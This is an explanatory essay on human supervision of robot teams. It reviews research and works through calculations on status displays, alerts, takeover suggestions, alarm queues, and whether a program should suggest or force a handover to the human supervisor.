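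But the simulation paused while people were deciding. They took about nine seconds longer per choice with the fullest display than with the basic map, and without the pause, robot 5 would keep drifting during that time.

A passive display may also not be enough. In the outdoor trials by Jiang and colleagues, NASA-TLX workload scores averaged 51.5 when people had a map but no alerts, compared with 39.5 with the learned alerts. Participants said that watching several panels was hard and that alerts were most useful while they were busy checking objects. The map didn't include trust estimates, so the trials didn't test the best possible status display, but even a very good display doesn't help a supervisor who is looking elsewhere.

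Warnings can get a supervisor's attention but may also narrow it. In *Show Me What's Wrong*, Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (2024) asked people to watch three or six simulated robots, with or without warning icons in a list beside the map. Every five seconds, a robot left its path. If nobody helped within six seconds, it either recovered or stopped. The analysis covered 21 people.

With six robots, the icons cut the median number of stopped robots from two to none, and people reacted about two seconds faster. The average score rose by 172 points out of a possible 9,000, a gain of about 2%. With three robots, the icons made no significant difference to the score.

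In interviews, more than half of the participants said that with the icons, they used the map mainly to steer robots back to their paths, not to monitor them. Bahodi and colleagues warn that people who do this can lose their overview of the whole group. Most participants also preferred to correct straying robots themselves, partly because they couldn't tell which would recover on their own. One asked to see the chance that a robot would recover, which is close to what a trust estimate provides.

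Putting the information where people already look may help them keep that overview. Several participants wanted the warnings on the map itself. In another of Skraaning and Jamieson's experiments, nuclear operators noticed fewer problems and checked information less often when they had separate displays for an automated system that ran the whole plant. In two earlier experiments, workload was lower and responses were faster when information appeared beside the equipment on the existing screens. The earlier experiments also used different automation, so the position of the displays may not explain the whole difference.

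Sound is another option, since the supervisor can hear it while looking at robot 2. *A comparison of audible visual and multi modal communication* (2024) found that supervisors' awareness depended on how the robots communicated, especially when they had more robots to supervise. Combining different kinds of cues helped them stay aware.

Designers could also keep the basic display small and show details only on request. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested this with another vehicle-selection task. People asked for the detailed display on 41% of missions, and more often when a mission seemed difficult. But they didn't ask for it more often when a mistake would have worse consequences for them, and their decisions were no more accurate than with a fixed display. The approach could work even less well in an emergency, because asking for details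 takes attention, and a supervisor who hasn't noticed robot 5 won't ask about it.

A display could instead adapt to the person using it. In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) recorded people's eye movements as they watched two robots through six video feeds, then asked them why they had looked from one feed to another. Some viewing patterns were common to several people, but others varied, so a layout that suits one supervisor may distract another. Attune helps designers understand these differences before the robots go into service, but the study didn't test whether adapting the robots or the display improves supervision.

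Eye tracking could also show whether a supervisor has taken in a warning. Li, Li and Lyu (2025), in *Tracking the Unseen and Unaware*, used controllers' eye movements to sort their responses to warnings into four types, with 80% precision. They also found that continuous warnings made controllers less aware of the warnings but better at anticipating what would happen. A program that classified responses this way could hide robot 5's details until the supervisor seemed to have missed its falling estimate. At 80% precision, though, about one in five of its classifications would be wrong, and it would sometimes interrupt a supervisor who had seen the estimate and decided to stay with robot 2.

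## The case for suggesting which robot to take over

A status display helps a supervisor only if she reads it, and she still has to compare the robots herself. If the system suggests which robot to take over, she only has to check that one.

This can save seconds. Suppose she is watching robot 2 and needs three seconds to check each of the other five camera views. If she checks them in random order, she takes nine seconds on average, and fifteen at worst, to find that robot 5 is drifting. With a suggestion, she can go straight to robot 5 and confirm the problem in three seconds. Delays like this add up across a team. Bahodi and colleagues cite research in which the estimated number of vehicles one person could manage fell by 36–67% once the model included time vehicles spend waiting for attention.

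Without a suggestion, she might not start looking at all, because robot 5 has reported no fault.

She can also refuse a suggestion when the program is wrong, though how much this helps depends on how well she chooses which ones to refuse. Suppose 80% of suggestions are right, following a right one gains 3.5 points, following a wrong one loses 4, and refusing either scores 0. If she followed them all, she would gain 0.8 × 3.5 − 0.2 × 4 = 2.0 points on average. If she refuses half of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones, the average rises to 2.12. But if she refuses 20% of the right ones, it falls to 1.84. With these figures, being able to refuse raises her average only if she is more than 3.5 times as likely to refuse a wrong suggestion as a right one.

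People don't always manage to reject only the wrong advice. The students in the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues turned down right advice too. The supervisor in the van has a better chance if she knows something that the program doesn't, such as that robot 2's picture may show a hand. Crandall and colleagues concluded that in unpredictable settings a model's predictions should guide people's attention and not dictate it, so that people can use their judgement and experience.

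### Asking for consent

After a plain suggestion, the supervisor has to select robot 5, bring up its camera and take the joystick herself. Under management by consent, the program prepares the switch and she only has to press "accept".

If the supervisor doesn't respond to a request, her silence counts as a refusal. This default is sensible for robot 2's route, because robot 2 can wait safely, but risky for robot 5, which has 40 seconds before it reaches the ramp. If a takeover would gain 3.5 points and she misses one request in five, the missed requests lower the average gain by 0.7 points per request.

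A "not now" button would let the program distinguish a supervisor who has refused from one who hasn't seen the message. Requests should also expire, because the robot's situation may change before the supervisor accepts. A minute later, robot 5 may have recovered or may already be at the bottom of the ramp.

### All the alarms or one at a time

Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University studied how far a program should narrow the supervisor's choice of which robot to help. They treated robots that needed help as customers in a queue and the supervisor as the clerk who serves them. Queueing theory has proven rules for the best order of service, so a program that chose the next robot might help the team do more work. This would work only if people could follow the program's choices without losing efficiency, an assumption the researchers called the attention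 scheduling hypothesis.

*Effects of Alarms on Control of Robot Teams* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2011) compared three control screens. One had no alarms. The "Open-queue" screen listed every robot and marked the failed ones in yellow. The "FIFO" (first in, first out) screen showed failed robots one at a time, in the order they failed.

People used these screens to search for victims in a simulated building full of desks and chairs. The robots followed set routes. At certain points a robot failed, and the person had to drive it to the next point on its route, where its software resumed control. To record a victim, the person had to spot the victim in a small camera picture, select the robot, work out where it was and which way it faced, and mark the victim's location on a map.

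In *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues analysed data from 30 people, who each supervised six robots for 15 minutes with each screen. The number of victims found and the area searched did not differ significantly between screens, but people responded faster with the Open-queue, which showed all the alarms. Failed robots waited a total of 933 seconds to be selected with the Open-queue, 1,120 with FIFO and 1,210 without alarms, though only the difference between the Open-queue and no alarms was significant. Once a victim had appeared on a robot's camera, people selected that robot significantly faster with the Open-queue than with FIFO or no alarms.

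Every failure in this experiment was equally hard to repair, so the order of repairs should not have mattered. Under the hypothesis, FIFO should have done as well as the Open-queue, but it did worse on the victim measure.

One measure of situation awareness, the time people took to mark a victim after selecting the robot, is hard to interpret because Lewis and colleagues report it inconsistently. In the text of their paper, this time was longest with the Open-queue (17.6 seconds, compared with 14.9 without alarms), but their summary table shows the opposite result.

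In the next experiment, reported in *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (2012), Chien, Lewis and colleagues gave the program a better rule, shortest job first. Suppose three robots fail in turn and need 60, 20 and 10 seconds of work. If the supervisor repairs them in the order they failed, they are running again after 60, 80 and 90 seconds, an average of 77. If she works from the shortest job to the longest, they are running again after 10, 30 and 90 seconds, an average of 43.

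Thirty people each supervised eight robots with each of three screens. A robot could get stuck, respond to commands two or three seconds late, lose its camera picture or stop updating its position on the map. The researchers had already timed ten other people fixing these problems to find out which took the least time, and the map problem took the most.

| Average result | Open-queue | One alarm, shortest job first | One alarm, FIFO |
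|---|---|---|---|
| Failures resolved | 17.8 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| Victims seen by a camera but not marked | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| False victim marks | 1.13 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Time between selecting robots and marking victims | 389 s | 478 s | 583 s |
| Distance travelled by the robots | 321 m | 310 m | 293 m |

The three screens all differed significantly in the number of missed victims. People using FIFO made significantly more false marks than those using either of the other screens, and they resolved fewer failures and marked more slowly than those using the Open-queue. People using Shortest job first resolved more failures than those using FIFO and marked more slowly than those using the Open-queue, but both differences fell just short of significance. The number of victims found, the distance travelled and overall workload did not differ significantly, although people found the Open-queue more frustrating.

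Lewis and colleagues suggest that people missed more victims with the Open-queue because choosing which robot to repair took attention. But a running robot also passes more victims than one waiting for help. People who repair more robots therefore have more victims to miss, so the count of missed victims doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Chien and colleagues concluded that a program can schedule people's attention effectively, because shortest job first matched the best screen on every measure except missed victims. From the same data, Lewis and colleagues concluded that the experiments failed to confirm the hypothesis, because the best possible order should have beaten the Open-queue but only matched it.

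The researchers called the one-alarm screens "forced" queues, but these screens narrowed the choice without taking over control. People could not see the next alarm until they repaired the current robot or pressed a "Dead" button to write it off. They could still select any robot by clicking its camera picture, and no robot switched to manual control until they chose to drive it. A one-alarm screen differs from an ordinary suggestion because it hides the other alarms. None of these screens both showed every alarm and recommended one.

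The best order for a queue may also be wrong when a robot needs urgent help. If robot 5 needed the longest repair, shortest job first would leave it until last, even as it slid towards the ramp. A program that ranked robots by the gain from a takeover would put it first.

### When the alarms are unreliable

Trust estimates will sometimes miss a failing robot. Chien, Lin and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of missed failures in *Attention allocation for human multi-robot control*. Each of 48 students supervised six robots for 15 minutes, with either the Open-queue or alarms shown one at a time, shortest job first. The system reported 90% of failures to some students and 50% to others.

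With the Open-queue, students resolved more failures when the alarms were reliable, but they marked a smaller share of the victims that came into view. Neither difference quite reached statistical significance. The researchers think the steady stream of alarms distracted students from marking victims, which was their main task. With one alarm at a time, reliability made little difference to either result.

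That stability may partly mean that students weren't relying on the one-alarm screen, so it isn't clear evidence in the screen's favor. They selected robots from the alarm panel less often than students with the Open-queue did, and from the camera pictures more often. The researchers also fitted a statistical model that grouped the sequence of clicks into a few typical activities. Using the alarm panel was one of these activities with the Open-queue, but was too rare to appear in the model for one alarm at a time.

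Students with the Open-queue adapted when the alarms were poor. In the model, they turned to the cameras 30% of the time after setting a robot back to automatic, but almost never did so when the alarms were reliable.

*Effects of Unreliable Automation in Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2012), an earlier report on the experiment, concluded that the two screens were equal in performance. Both papers cover only failures that the system did not report. The experiment had no false alarms, in which a suggestion sends the supervisor to a robot that is doing well.

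### Why better guidance failed to help

Lewis and colleagues offered two explanations for why the theoretically best order did not give the best results. One was a loss of volition. People who choose the next robot themselves can start thinking about it before they switch, while people who follow an alarm switch without that preparation. The other was that people who choose for themselves might favour robots close to the last one, which takes less reorientation because nearby robots share landmarks.

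In *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots* (2014), Lewis, Chien and colleagues tested the distance explanation by measuring how far apart successive robots were. The measurements don't support the abstract's suggestion that closeness may help to explain the result. In the first experiment, the average distance was 23.1 when people could see all the alarms and 22.7 with FIFO (the paper gives no unit). In the second, it was 42.6 with all the alarms, 43.0 with shortest job first and 45.4 with FIFO. None of these differences was significant.

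The test counted every switch between robots, including those people made to look for victims. People chose those switches freely with every screen, so including them would dilute any difference in the switches that followed alarms. The researchers still dropped the distance explanation and called the cause unsolved.

Volition remains a possible explanation, but neither experiment measured it. Missing information is another, since people given a single alarm learned little about the other robots and had to reassess the situation at each switch. People may also have ignored guidance that conflicted with their own plans, which would fit the clicks in the 2018 experiment. If hidden information or conflicting plans caused the trouble, an ordinary suggestion should cause less of it, because the supervisor can still see every robot and refuse.

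### Advice during search-and-rescue missions

Programs that give explicit advice have had more encouraging results. In *Intelligent Agent Supporting Human-Multi-Robot Team Collaboration*, Rosenfeld, Agmon and colleagues (2015) built a program that advised the supervisor what to do next. In trials with 44 non-experts, the advice significantly improved both the team's performance and people's satisfaction. *Human-Multi-Robot Team Collaboration using Advising* reports similar performance gains with large robot teams in search and rescue and in a warehouse.

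Rosenfeld, Maksimov and colleagues explain that the program chose its advice by looking only one step ahead. This keeps the calculation simple but can produce a poor sequence of advice. Suppose helping robot A gains 2 points but only if the supervisor does it now, while helping robot B gains 3 points at any time in the next minute. A program that looks one step ahead picks B and misses the chance to help A, although helping A and then B would gain 5 points.

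In *Assessing the Impact of Alerts on the Human Supervisor's Decision-Making Performance*, Al-Hussaini, Guan and colleagues (2024) studied missions with patchy communications, where supervisors had to judge the robots' current state and what would probably happen next. Their system warned of risks and suggested new tasks for the robots. It used rules of thumb to select possible tasks, then simulated the mission forward to estimate how each would turn out.

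Supervisors made better and faster decisions with the system, and the missions went better. They needed little training. But the system combined warnings with suggestions, so the improvement isn't evidence for suggestions alone.

People who trusted automation more performed better with the alerts, and people who scored high on agreeableness and conscientiousness gained the most, so a sceptical supervisor might get much less from the same advice. But replacing her judgement would defeat one purpose of having a supervisor. Al-Hussaini, Gregory and colleagues argue in *An Alert-Generation Framework for Improving Resiliency in Human-Supervised, Multi-Agent Teams* that missions need human supervision so that the decision-maker's own attitude to risk determines what the robots do.

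Advice works better when the program is selective. In the outdoor trials by Jiang and colleagues, 63% of the learned alerts led the person to step in and the robot to make progress, compared with 47% of the simple alerts. On average, about four learned alerts per session did not have this result, compared with about nine simple ones. People still rated the two kinds almost equally useful.

### When people accept a suggestion

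A suggestion can help only if the supervisor accepts it at the right times. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) modelled this for drivers of automated cars in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*. The car suggested a manoeuvre, and the driver chose whether to follow the suggestion.

The researchers first asked 315 people to rate each combination of suggestion and choice from −10 to 10, assuming that the car was always right. For a possible collision at a junction, the average ratings were:

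| Driver's choice | Car suggests avoiding | Car suggests not avoiding |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | 5.57 | 0.25 |
| Do not avoid | −3.96 | 2.77 |

A real car is sometimes wrong, so the model weights these ratings by its accuracy, *p*:

value of a choice = *p* × rating under this suggestion + (1 − *p*) × rating under the opposite suggestion

Suppose the car suggests not avoiding and is right 90% of the time. Following the suggestion is worth 0.9 × 2.77 − 0.1 × 3.96 = 2.10, and avoiding anyway is worth 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 5.57 = 0.78, so the driver should follow it. At 60% accuracy, following is worth only 0.08 and avoiding is worth 2.38, so the driver should refuse.

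The two values are equal at an accuracy of about 79%. For the opposite suggestion, to avoid a collision, the threshold is about 21%. People can therefore reasonably accept a system's suggestion to be cautious but ignore the same system's suggestion to take a risk.

In a simulator, 54 people then made these choices by pressing keys, after the car told them its accuracy. With no time limit, they took 3.5 seconds on average, and the value of their choices was about 15% below the best possible. They followed suggestions more often when the stated accuracy was higher, but always less often than that accuracy warranted.

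Another 54 people decided under a time limit, with accuracy fixed at 90%. Their choices fell 24% short of the best possible value with 2.5 seconds, 38% with 1.5 seconds and 49% with half a second. Under the half-second limit, they followed the car more often in the collision task and chose the cautious option more often when overtaking or selecting a route.

"Best possible" means best according to the questionnaire's average ratings, so a driver with unusual priorities could choose sensibly and still seem irrational. The drivers also didn't have to steer after deciding, whereas a supervisor who takes over robot 5 must steer it.

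A robot's record may also affect whether people agree to help it. Bahodi and colleagues describe an experiment in which 81.3% of people who had not seen a robot fail were willing to help it, compared with 59.4% of those who had seen it make two major errors. That could be a problem for takeover suggestions, since the robots that most need help have often just failed.

### What a suggestion should contain

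For robot 5, a useful message might be: "Take over robot 5. Its tracks are slipping towards the ramp, and it probably needs you. Decide within 20 seconds. Robot 2 is safe to leave, but its picture hasn't been checked."

The suggestion names one robot, but the other alarms should stay on the screen. People responded to victims faster with the Open-queue than with FIFO, and the supervisor may know a reason to choose a different robot.

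The reason, "tracks slipping", gives her something to check on the camera. In the trials by Jiang and colleagues, people relied mainly on visible signs, such as stopping, slowing down or going back over the same ground, to judge that a robot needed help. Robot 5 shows none of these signs, so without a reason she could easily take the suggestion for a mistake.

The stated confidence should be the chance that a takeover will help, which is different from the program's trust estimate for the robot. Suppose robot 5's true chance of success is either 0.1 or 0.8, and the program's estimate of 0.4 is the weighted average of the two. The probability that the true chance is 0.1 is then 4 in 7, or about 57%. On the earlier figures, a takeover gains 6.5 points if the true chance is 0.1 and loses 0.5 points if it is 0.8. The program should therefore state 57% confidence that a takeover would help, even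 though its trust estimate is 40%.

Even 57% could mislead her, because it sounds like a weak recommendation. The average gain is still 3.5 points, since a missed takeover loses far more points than a needless one, so the message should also mention the ramp.

The deadline should be the last moment when accepting would still be useful, which is before robot 5 reaches the ramp. The robot will get there in 40 seconds and the takeover takes 20, so she has 20 seconds to decide. If she takes as long to decide as the drivers with no time limit, the suggestion has to appear at least 23.5 seconds before the robot reaches the ramp.

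A very early suggestion has a drawback too. Bahodi and colleagues cite a driving study in which people had less confidence in a system that often warned them early of a skid, perhaps because they thought it couldn't recognise real danger.

Finally, the supervisor needs to know what will happen to robot 2 while she is away. The robot can wait safely, but its unchecked picture may show a person who can't. Although the program can assess the robot's safety, only she can judge how much the picture matters. The reminder should stay on the screen until she returns to the picture. Chien and colleagues describe earlier systems that listed interrupted tasks or recent changes to help people resume their work, but warn that a long list can itself be distracting. A single line about robot 2's picture would probably be enough.

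## The case for forcing the supervisor to take control

A suggestion about robot 5 achieves nothing if the supervisor is still studying robot 2's picture when her 20 seconds run out. Supporters of forced control expect this to happen often, because she is most likely to miss an offer of help when she is busiest. They also argue that she may pick the wrong robot even if she looks up, and that picking one takes time she can't spare.

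The engineer William Rouse argued in 1988 that anyone with enough attention to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task with little or no help from it (quoted in Inagaki, 2003, *Adaptive Automation*). The aid therefore sometimes has to start without waiting for a request.

Three experiments that Inagaki reviews partly support this, although they concerned forced automation rather than forced handover. In one, people seemed to gain less from automation they had to switch on themselves when their workload could jump without warning. In another, tired people were less likely to switch it on. But in the third, people managed one of their tasks more efficiently when they decided for themselves.

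### The cost of choosing

Some of the best evidence that people schedule their own work badly comes from hospitals. *Discretionary Task Ordering* analysed 2.4 million diagnoses by radiologists, who could read the scans in their queues out of order. Cases reached the queues at random, so the researchers could estimate how reordering affected productivity.

Doctors tended to group similar scans together and to read the quick ones first. Both habits made them less productive, especially reading the quick ones first. Productivity rose when similar scans happened to arrive together, so grouping was useful, but the time doctors spent arranging it outweighed the benefit. A program that assigned the next robot to the supervisor would save the time spent choosing one.

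The loss shrank as doctors gained experience, so an expert supervisor might benefit less from giving up the choice. But robot 5 keeps moving while the supervisor decides, unlike a scan, which stays the same while a doctor decides whether to read it.

People can also do worse by rejecting good advice. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) cites a field experiment at a car-parts retailer, where merchants overrode about 71% of a program's recommendations. Profitability fell by 5.77% as a result.

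### Two seconds to decide

Inagaki's main example is an engine failure during take-off. Below a certain speed, called V1, the aircraft can still stop on the runway, so the pilot should brake. Above V1, the pilot should take off and then make an emergency landing. The pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide what to do and start to slow the aircraft. At 70 metres per second, an aircraft covers 140 metres in two seconds.

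Inagaki built a probability model to compare the expected losses when the pilot decides and when the computer does. In the model, the alert may be false, and the pilot may hesitate or misread the situation, since a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms. The loss from a wrong or late decision depends on the circumstances.

In a 2000 paper on the model, Inagaki proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should always have authority. The pilot should decide when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should decide when it has almost reached V1 and the pilot might hesitate. Between those speeds, who should decide depends on the situation.

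Cockpit displays showed "Engine failure", which means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot had to work out which applied. Inagaki proposed showing "Go" or "Abort" instead, which would make the suggestion clearer and leave authority with the pilot. But in later experiments by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, better displays alone did not make decisions as accurate as they were when authority could pass to the computer. This is strong evidence for forcing a transfer of control, because the alternative tested was a well-designed instruction.

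Asking for consent can also be slow. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated the response to a burst pipe in a nuclear reactor at three levels of automation. The response finished soonest when the automation went ahead unless the operator vetoed it, and the operator's workload was lowest when the automation acted without asking. The third level, waiting for consent, was best on neither measure, although the operators were simulated too.

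### Why an action can beat a warning

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, made a more general argument using cars. Suppose the car in front brakes hard and the driver behind doesn't react. A computer can either sound a warning or apply the brakes. In both cases, it must first detect the danger and then detect that the driver is doing nothing about it. The chances of preventing a crash are:

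with a warning = P(detects danger) × P(detects inaction) × P(driver responds)

with automatic braking = P(detects danger) × P(detects inaction)

If the two detection rates are 0.95 and 0.98, automatic braking prevents 93% of these crashes. If drivers respond properly to 80% of warnings, warnings prevent only 74%. Warnings can't prevent more crashes than braking in this situation because they also depend on the driver's response.

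False alarms are the main argument against automatic action. With the same sensors, they are equally common under both policies, but a needless warning is annoying, while needless emergency braking may cause a rear-end crash. The computer can reduce false alarms by waiting for more data. This makes automatic braking more attractive relative to a warning, because waiting leaves the driver less time to respond and automatic braking doesn't depend on the driver's response.

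Inagaki and Sheridan applied the same reasoning to a driver who starts to change lanes without seeing a faster car coming from behind. The computer can warn the driver, make the steering wheel stiffer, or ignore the driver's steering for a moment. Ignoring the driver prevents the most crashes, but it blocks a safe lane change when the computer is wrong, whereas a driver can overcome a stiff wheel by pushing harder.

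Simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai tested these ideas with a computer that made no mistakes. When drivers disregarded warnings, the warnings prevented fewer crashes than the computer's own actions did. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept a car that ignored their steering. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine do something they have failed to do, but may resist when it stops them from doing what they want. Forcing the supervisor to take over robot 5 would do both, because she has neglected robot 5 and wants to stay with robot 2.

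### From taking control to giving it

These arguments mostly defend a machine that takes control away from a person. Inagaki's chapter also describes combat aircraft that pull up by themselves if the pilot ignores a ground warning. A forced handover instead gives the supervisor the joystick. Automatic brakes complete the action themselves, but the result of a handover still depends on how she responds.

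Robot 5 has a 0.4 chance of succeeding alone, and the supervisor has a 0.8 chance when she takes over willingly. If she accepts 60% of suggestions, the overall chance of success is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64. Forcing a handover is therefore better than suggesting one only if her chance of success after a sudden switch is above 0.64. If the surprise lowers her chance to 0.6, the suggestion is better.

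The case for forcing the supervisor to take control is stronger if she misses the suggestion. Robot 5 would then be operating alone, so she would only have to beat 0.4. But a supervisor too absorbed to notice a message may also be badly prepared to steer.

The argument about waiting is also weaker for robots. Automatic brakes can wait until almost the last moment, but a forced handover can come only a few seconds later than a suggestion. It saves the time the supervisor would spend noticing the message and deciding, but she still needs just as long to steer robot 5 to safety.

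For many robots, the closest equivalent of automatic braking is to stop. If robot 5 can hold its position on the slope, its software should keep it there while the supervisor finishes with robot 2. Forced handover makes more sense when stopping is impossible or dangerous, as with a robot that is already sliding.

More of the original argument holds for forced attention, because the computer makes the choice that the supervisor was too busy to make, and she doesn't have to steer before she is ready. But she still has to leave robot 2.

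### Programs that assign people to robots

Many scheduling programs assume that people will go wherever the program sends them. *HELP* (2026) describes something close to this in practice, with two people supervising twelve robots. One works on the floor and resets robots, while the other only drives them remotely. When a predictive model or the floor operator selects a robot for takeover, the system notifies the remote driver and sends that robot's camera view to the driver's VR headset. The driver has no other job to abandon, so much of the usual objection to an imposed switch does not apply.

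However, a system can rank robots by their need for attention without ordering the supervisor to take control. *FleetAgent* (2026) identifies which vehicles in a fleet are likely to need a remote operator and helps the operator quickly understand each vehicle's situation.

*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents a family of programs that assign a few people to a large fleet of robots, which learn from the help they receive. At each time step, the program gives every robot a priority score. Someone who is already helping a robot stays for a minimum time, and for longer if that robot still has a high priority. The program sends anyone who is free to the highest-scoring robot without a helper.

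The researchers' scoring rule gave first priority to robots that had failed and couldn't continue, then to robots whose software had low confidence about what to do, and then to those at high risk of failing. At the start, though, the program left failed robots idle so that people could spend their time teaching the others.

In simulations with 100 robots and ten supervisors, the new rule's return on human effort was up to 8.8 times that of rival rules. This return is roughly the number of completed tasks divided by the time people spent helping. But the supervisors were also programs, which always had full information about each robot's situation and could switch between robots instantly. The simulation therefore left out the main difficulties of forcing a person to switch. When two real people helped four robot arms push blocks, the new rule did only slightly better than its rivals.

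A scheduler can avoid some interruptions by letting people finish what they have started. *Optimal Real-time Scheduling of Human Attention* (Yao and Zhang, 2020) modelled robots whose performance falls while they work alone and rises while a person helps them. It proved that if only one robot needs help, the person should start immediately. If several need help at the same time, the scheduler looks ahead to find the order that loses the least performance. In simulation, this worked better than putting the most trusted robot first. But because the scheduler never interrupts a session, robot 5 might reach the ramp while the supervisor was still repairing robot 4.

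These two programs treat the person's ability as fixed, although people make more mistakes when they have more to do. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, included this effect. Their program classifies objects on a radar screen as hostile or non-hostile and refers some of them to a person, who makes the final decision. For each object, it calculates a referral index:

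referral index = expected cost if the program decides − expected cost if the person decides at this task load

The program refers the objects with the highest indices. It repeats the calculation for every possible number of referrals and chooses the number that saves the most.

In the experiment, participants lost 8 points for a false alarm and 12 for missing a hostile object. If the program calculates a 40% chance that an object is hostile, its expected loss is 4.8 points whichever answer it gives. A person who follows the instructions perfectly detects 87% of hostile objects and wrongly flags 4.6% of the others, for an expected loss of about 0.8 points. The referral index is the difference, about 4.0. For an object with a 5% chance of being hostile, the index is only about 0.2.

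Suppose a heavier load lowers the person's detection rate to 70% and raises the false-alarm rate to 20%. The indices become 2.4 and −1.1, so the program should keep the second object. Similarly, each extra robot a program sends to the supervisor may lower her chance of success with all the others.

Kaza and colleagues measured how accuracy changed with load in 18 people, then tested the program with 14 others. The penalty for errors was significantly lower than with a rule that referred seven random objects per round. The experiment shows that choosing which tasks to refer is useful, but it had no condition in which people chose for themselves.

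It also shows that people don't always do the work they're assigned. The researchers excluded anyone who completed less than 55% of the tasks, which removed 10 of the 28 people in the first experiment and 1 of the 15 in the second.

### When forcing beats suggesting

None of these programs settles whether forcing is better than suggesting. A simple calculation can show what the answer depends on. It uses five quantities, and all the figures here are illustrative:

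- *m* is the chance that the program picks the right robot.
- *s* is the chance that the supervisor picks it unaided.
- *a* is the share of choices in which she defers to the program's suggestion.
- *D* is how much more the right choice is worth than a wrong one.
- *d* is the extra cost of a forced interruption compared with a switch she chooses.

If the program forces its choice, she helps the right robot with probability *m*. If it makes a suggestion, she follows it with probability *a* and otherwise chooses for herself. Suppose that her decision to defer and her own mistakes have nothing to do with whether the program is right. She then helps the right robot with probability *am* + (1 − *a*)*s*. Subtracting this from *m* leaves (1 − *a*)(*m* − *s*), so forcing wins when

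(1 − *a*)(*m* − *s*)*D* > *d*

If *a* is 0.6, *m* is 0.8 and *s* is 0.5, a supervisor given suggestions helps the right robot 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 68% of the time. Forcing raises this to 80%. In the earlier three-robot example, the gap *D* between the best takeover and the others was 1.5 points, so the increase adds 0.12 × 1.5 = 0.18 points. Forcing is therefore better only if the extra interruption reduces the score by less than that. An ordinary switch in that example reduced the score by 0.5 points, so a forced switch could reduce it by up to 0.68.

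The limit changes a good deal with the other quantities. *D* stays at 1.5 in every row.

| Situation | *a* | *m* | *s* | Highest acceptable *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| She misses half of the suggestions she would have followed | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Better advice persuades her more often | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| She chooses as well as the program | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
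| The program is less accurate in a new building | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.06 |

The assumption of independence favours forcing, because a good supervisor is more likely to reject a wrong suggestion than a right one. Suppose she defers to 70% of right suggestions and 20% of wrong ones. She still defers 60% of the time, since 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6. But she now reaches the right robot 76% of the time, 56% by deferring and 20% by choosing for herself. That is only four percentage points below forcing, and the limit on *d* falls to 0.06.

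If the supervisor follows 80% of right suggestions and 10% of wrong ones, she helps the right robot 81% of the time. Forcing her to take control would then do worse than advising her, even if interruptions carried no extra penalty. The result depends heavily on how well she can tell good suggestions from bad ones.

The formula also treats each choice separately. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet apply a similar model to sequences of decisions, in which a person follows a program's policy some of the time and their usual policy otherwise. They prove that even rare departures from the program's advice can produce a much worse result than either policy alone.

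For example, suppose a two-step rescue of robot 5 is worth 4 points, staying with robot 2 is worth 3, and a half-finished rescue is worth nothing. If the supervisor follows each step's suggestion with probability 0.6, she completes the rescue 36% of the time, abandons it halfway 24% of the time and stays with robot 2 the other 40%. Her average is 0.36 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.64 points, less than the 3 she would have earned without advice.

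This could be an argument for forcing her to finish, but Grand-Clément and Pauphilet instead adjust the advice to how often the person is likely to follow it. *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (2023) presents a program that learns this rate as it runs. Making suggestions easier to accept can also help. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a study of a program that recommended box sizes in Alibaba's warehouses. Researchers changed the recommendations that workers seemed likely to reject, which cut rejections by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. A low value of *a* may therefore be a reason to improve the suggestions before forcing anyone to obey them.

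### When nobody knows how accurate the program is

The most serious objection to this calculation is that designers don't know *m* in new conditions, where robots are most likely to need help. A program that picks the right robot 80% of the time in a test building might do so only 40% of the time after an earthquake. With the other starting figures unchanged, forcing would then do harm even if it had no other drawbacks.

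The retail experiment supports this objection. Although the merchants' overrides reduced profitability on average, they increased it for products whose sales were still growing. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet say this suggests people have a greater advantage when the program has little past data.

Supporters of force can reply that they don't need an exact value of *m*. Rearranging the condition gives a minimum:

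*m* > *s* + *d* / ((1 − *a*)*D*)

If *d* is 0.1, the program has to be right more than 67% of the time with the starting figures. New conditions can also confuse the supervisor. If her accuracy falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the minimum drops to 47%, so a program that has become worse may still be the better guide. But this argument requires an estimate of *s* in those conditions, and she may adapt to them better than the program does.

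Another reply is to treat unfamiliarity as a reason to call a person. Fleet-DAgger does this by giving priority to robots whose software is uncertain about which action to take. In the test with real arms, however, uncertainty was a poor guide to which robots needed help. People sometimes chose arbitrarily between equally good pushes, so uncertainty could be high even when either push would have worked. And in a collapsed building, all six robots might be in unfamiliar surroundings, so unfamiliarity wouldn't determine which one to help first.

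Designers could instead measure *m* by letting the program make its choices silently while supervisors make their own, then replaying those situations in simulation to see which choices led to better results. They should do this before the program starts forcing switches, because afterwards nobody sees what the supervisor would have chosen. If the tests put *m* between 0.6 and 0.9, a cautious designer would use 0.6, which lowers the limit on *d* to 0.06.

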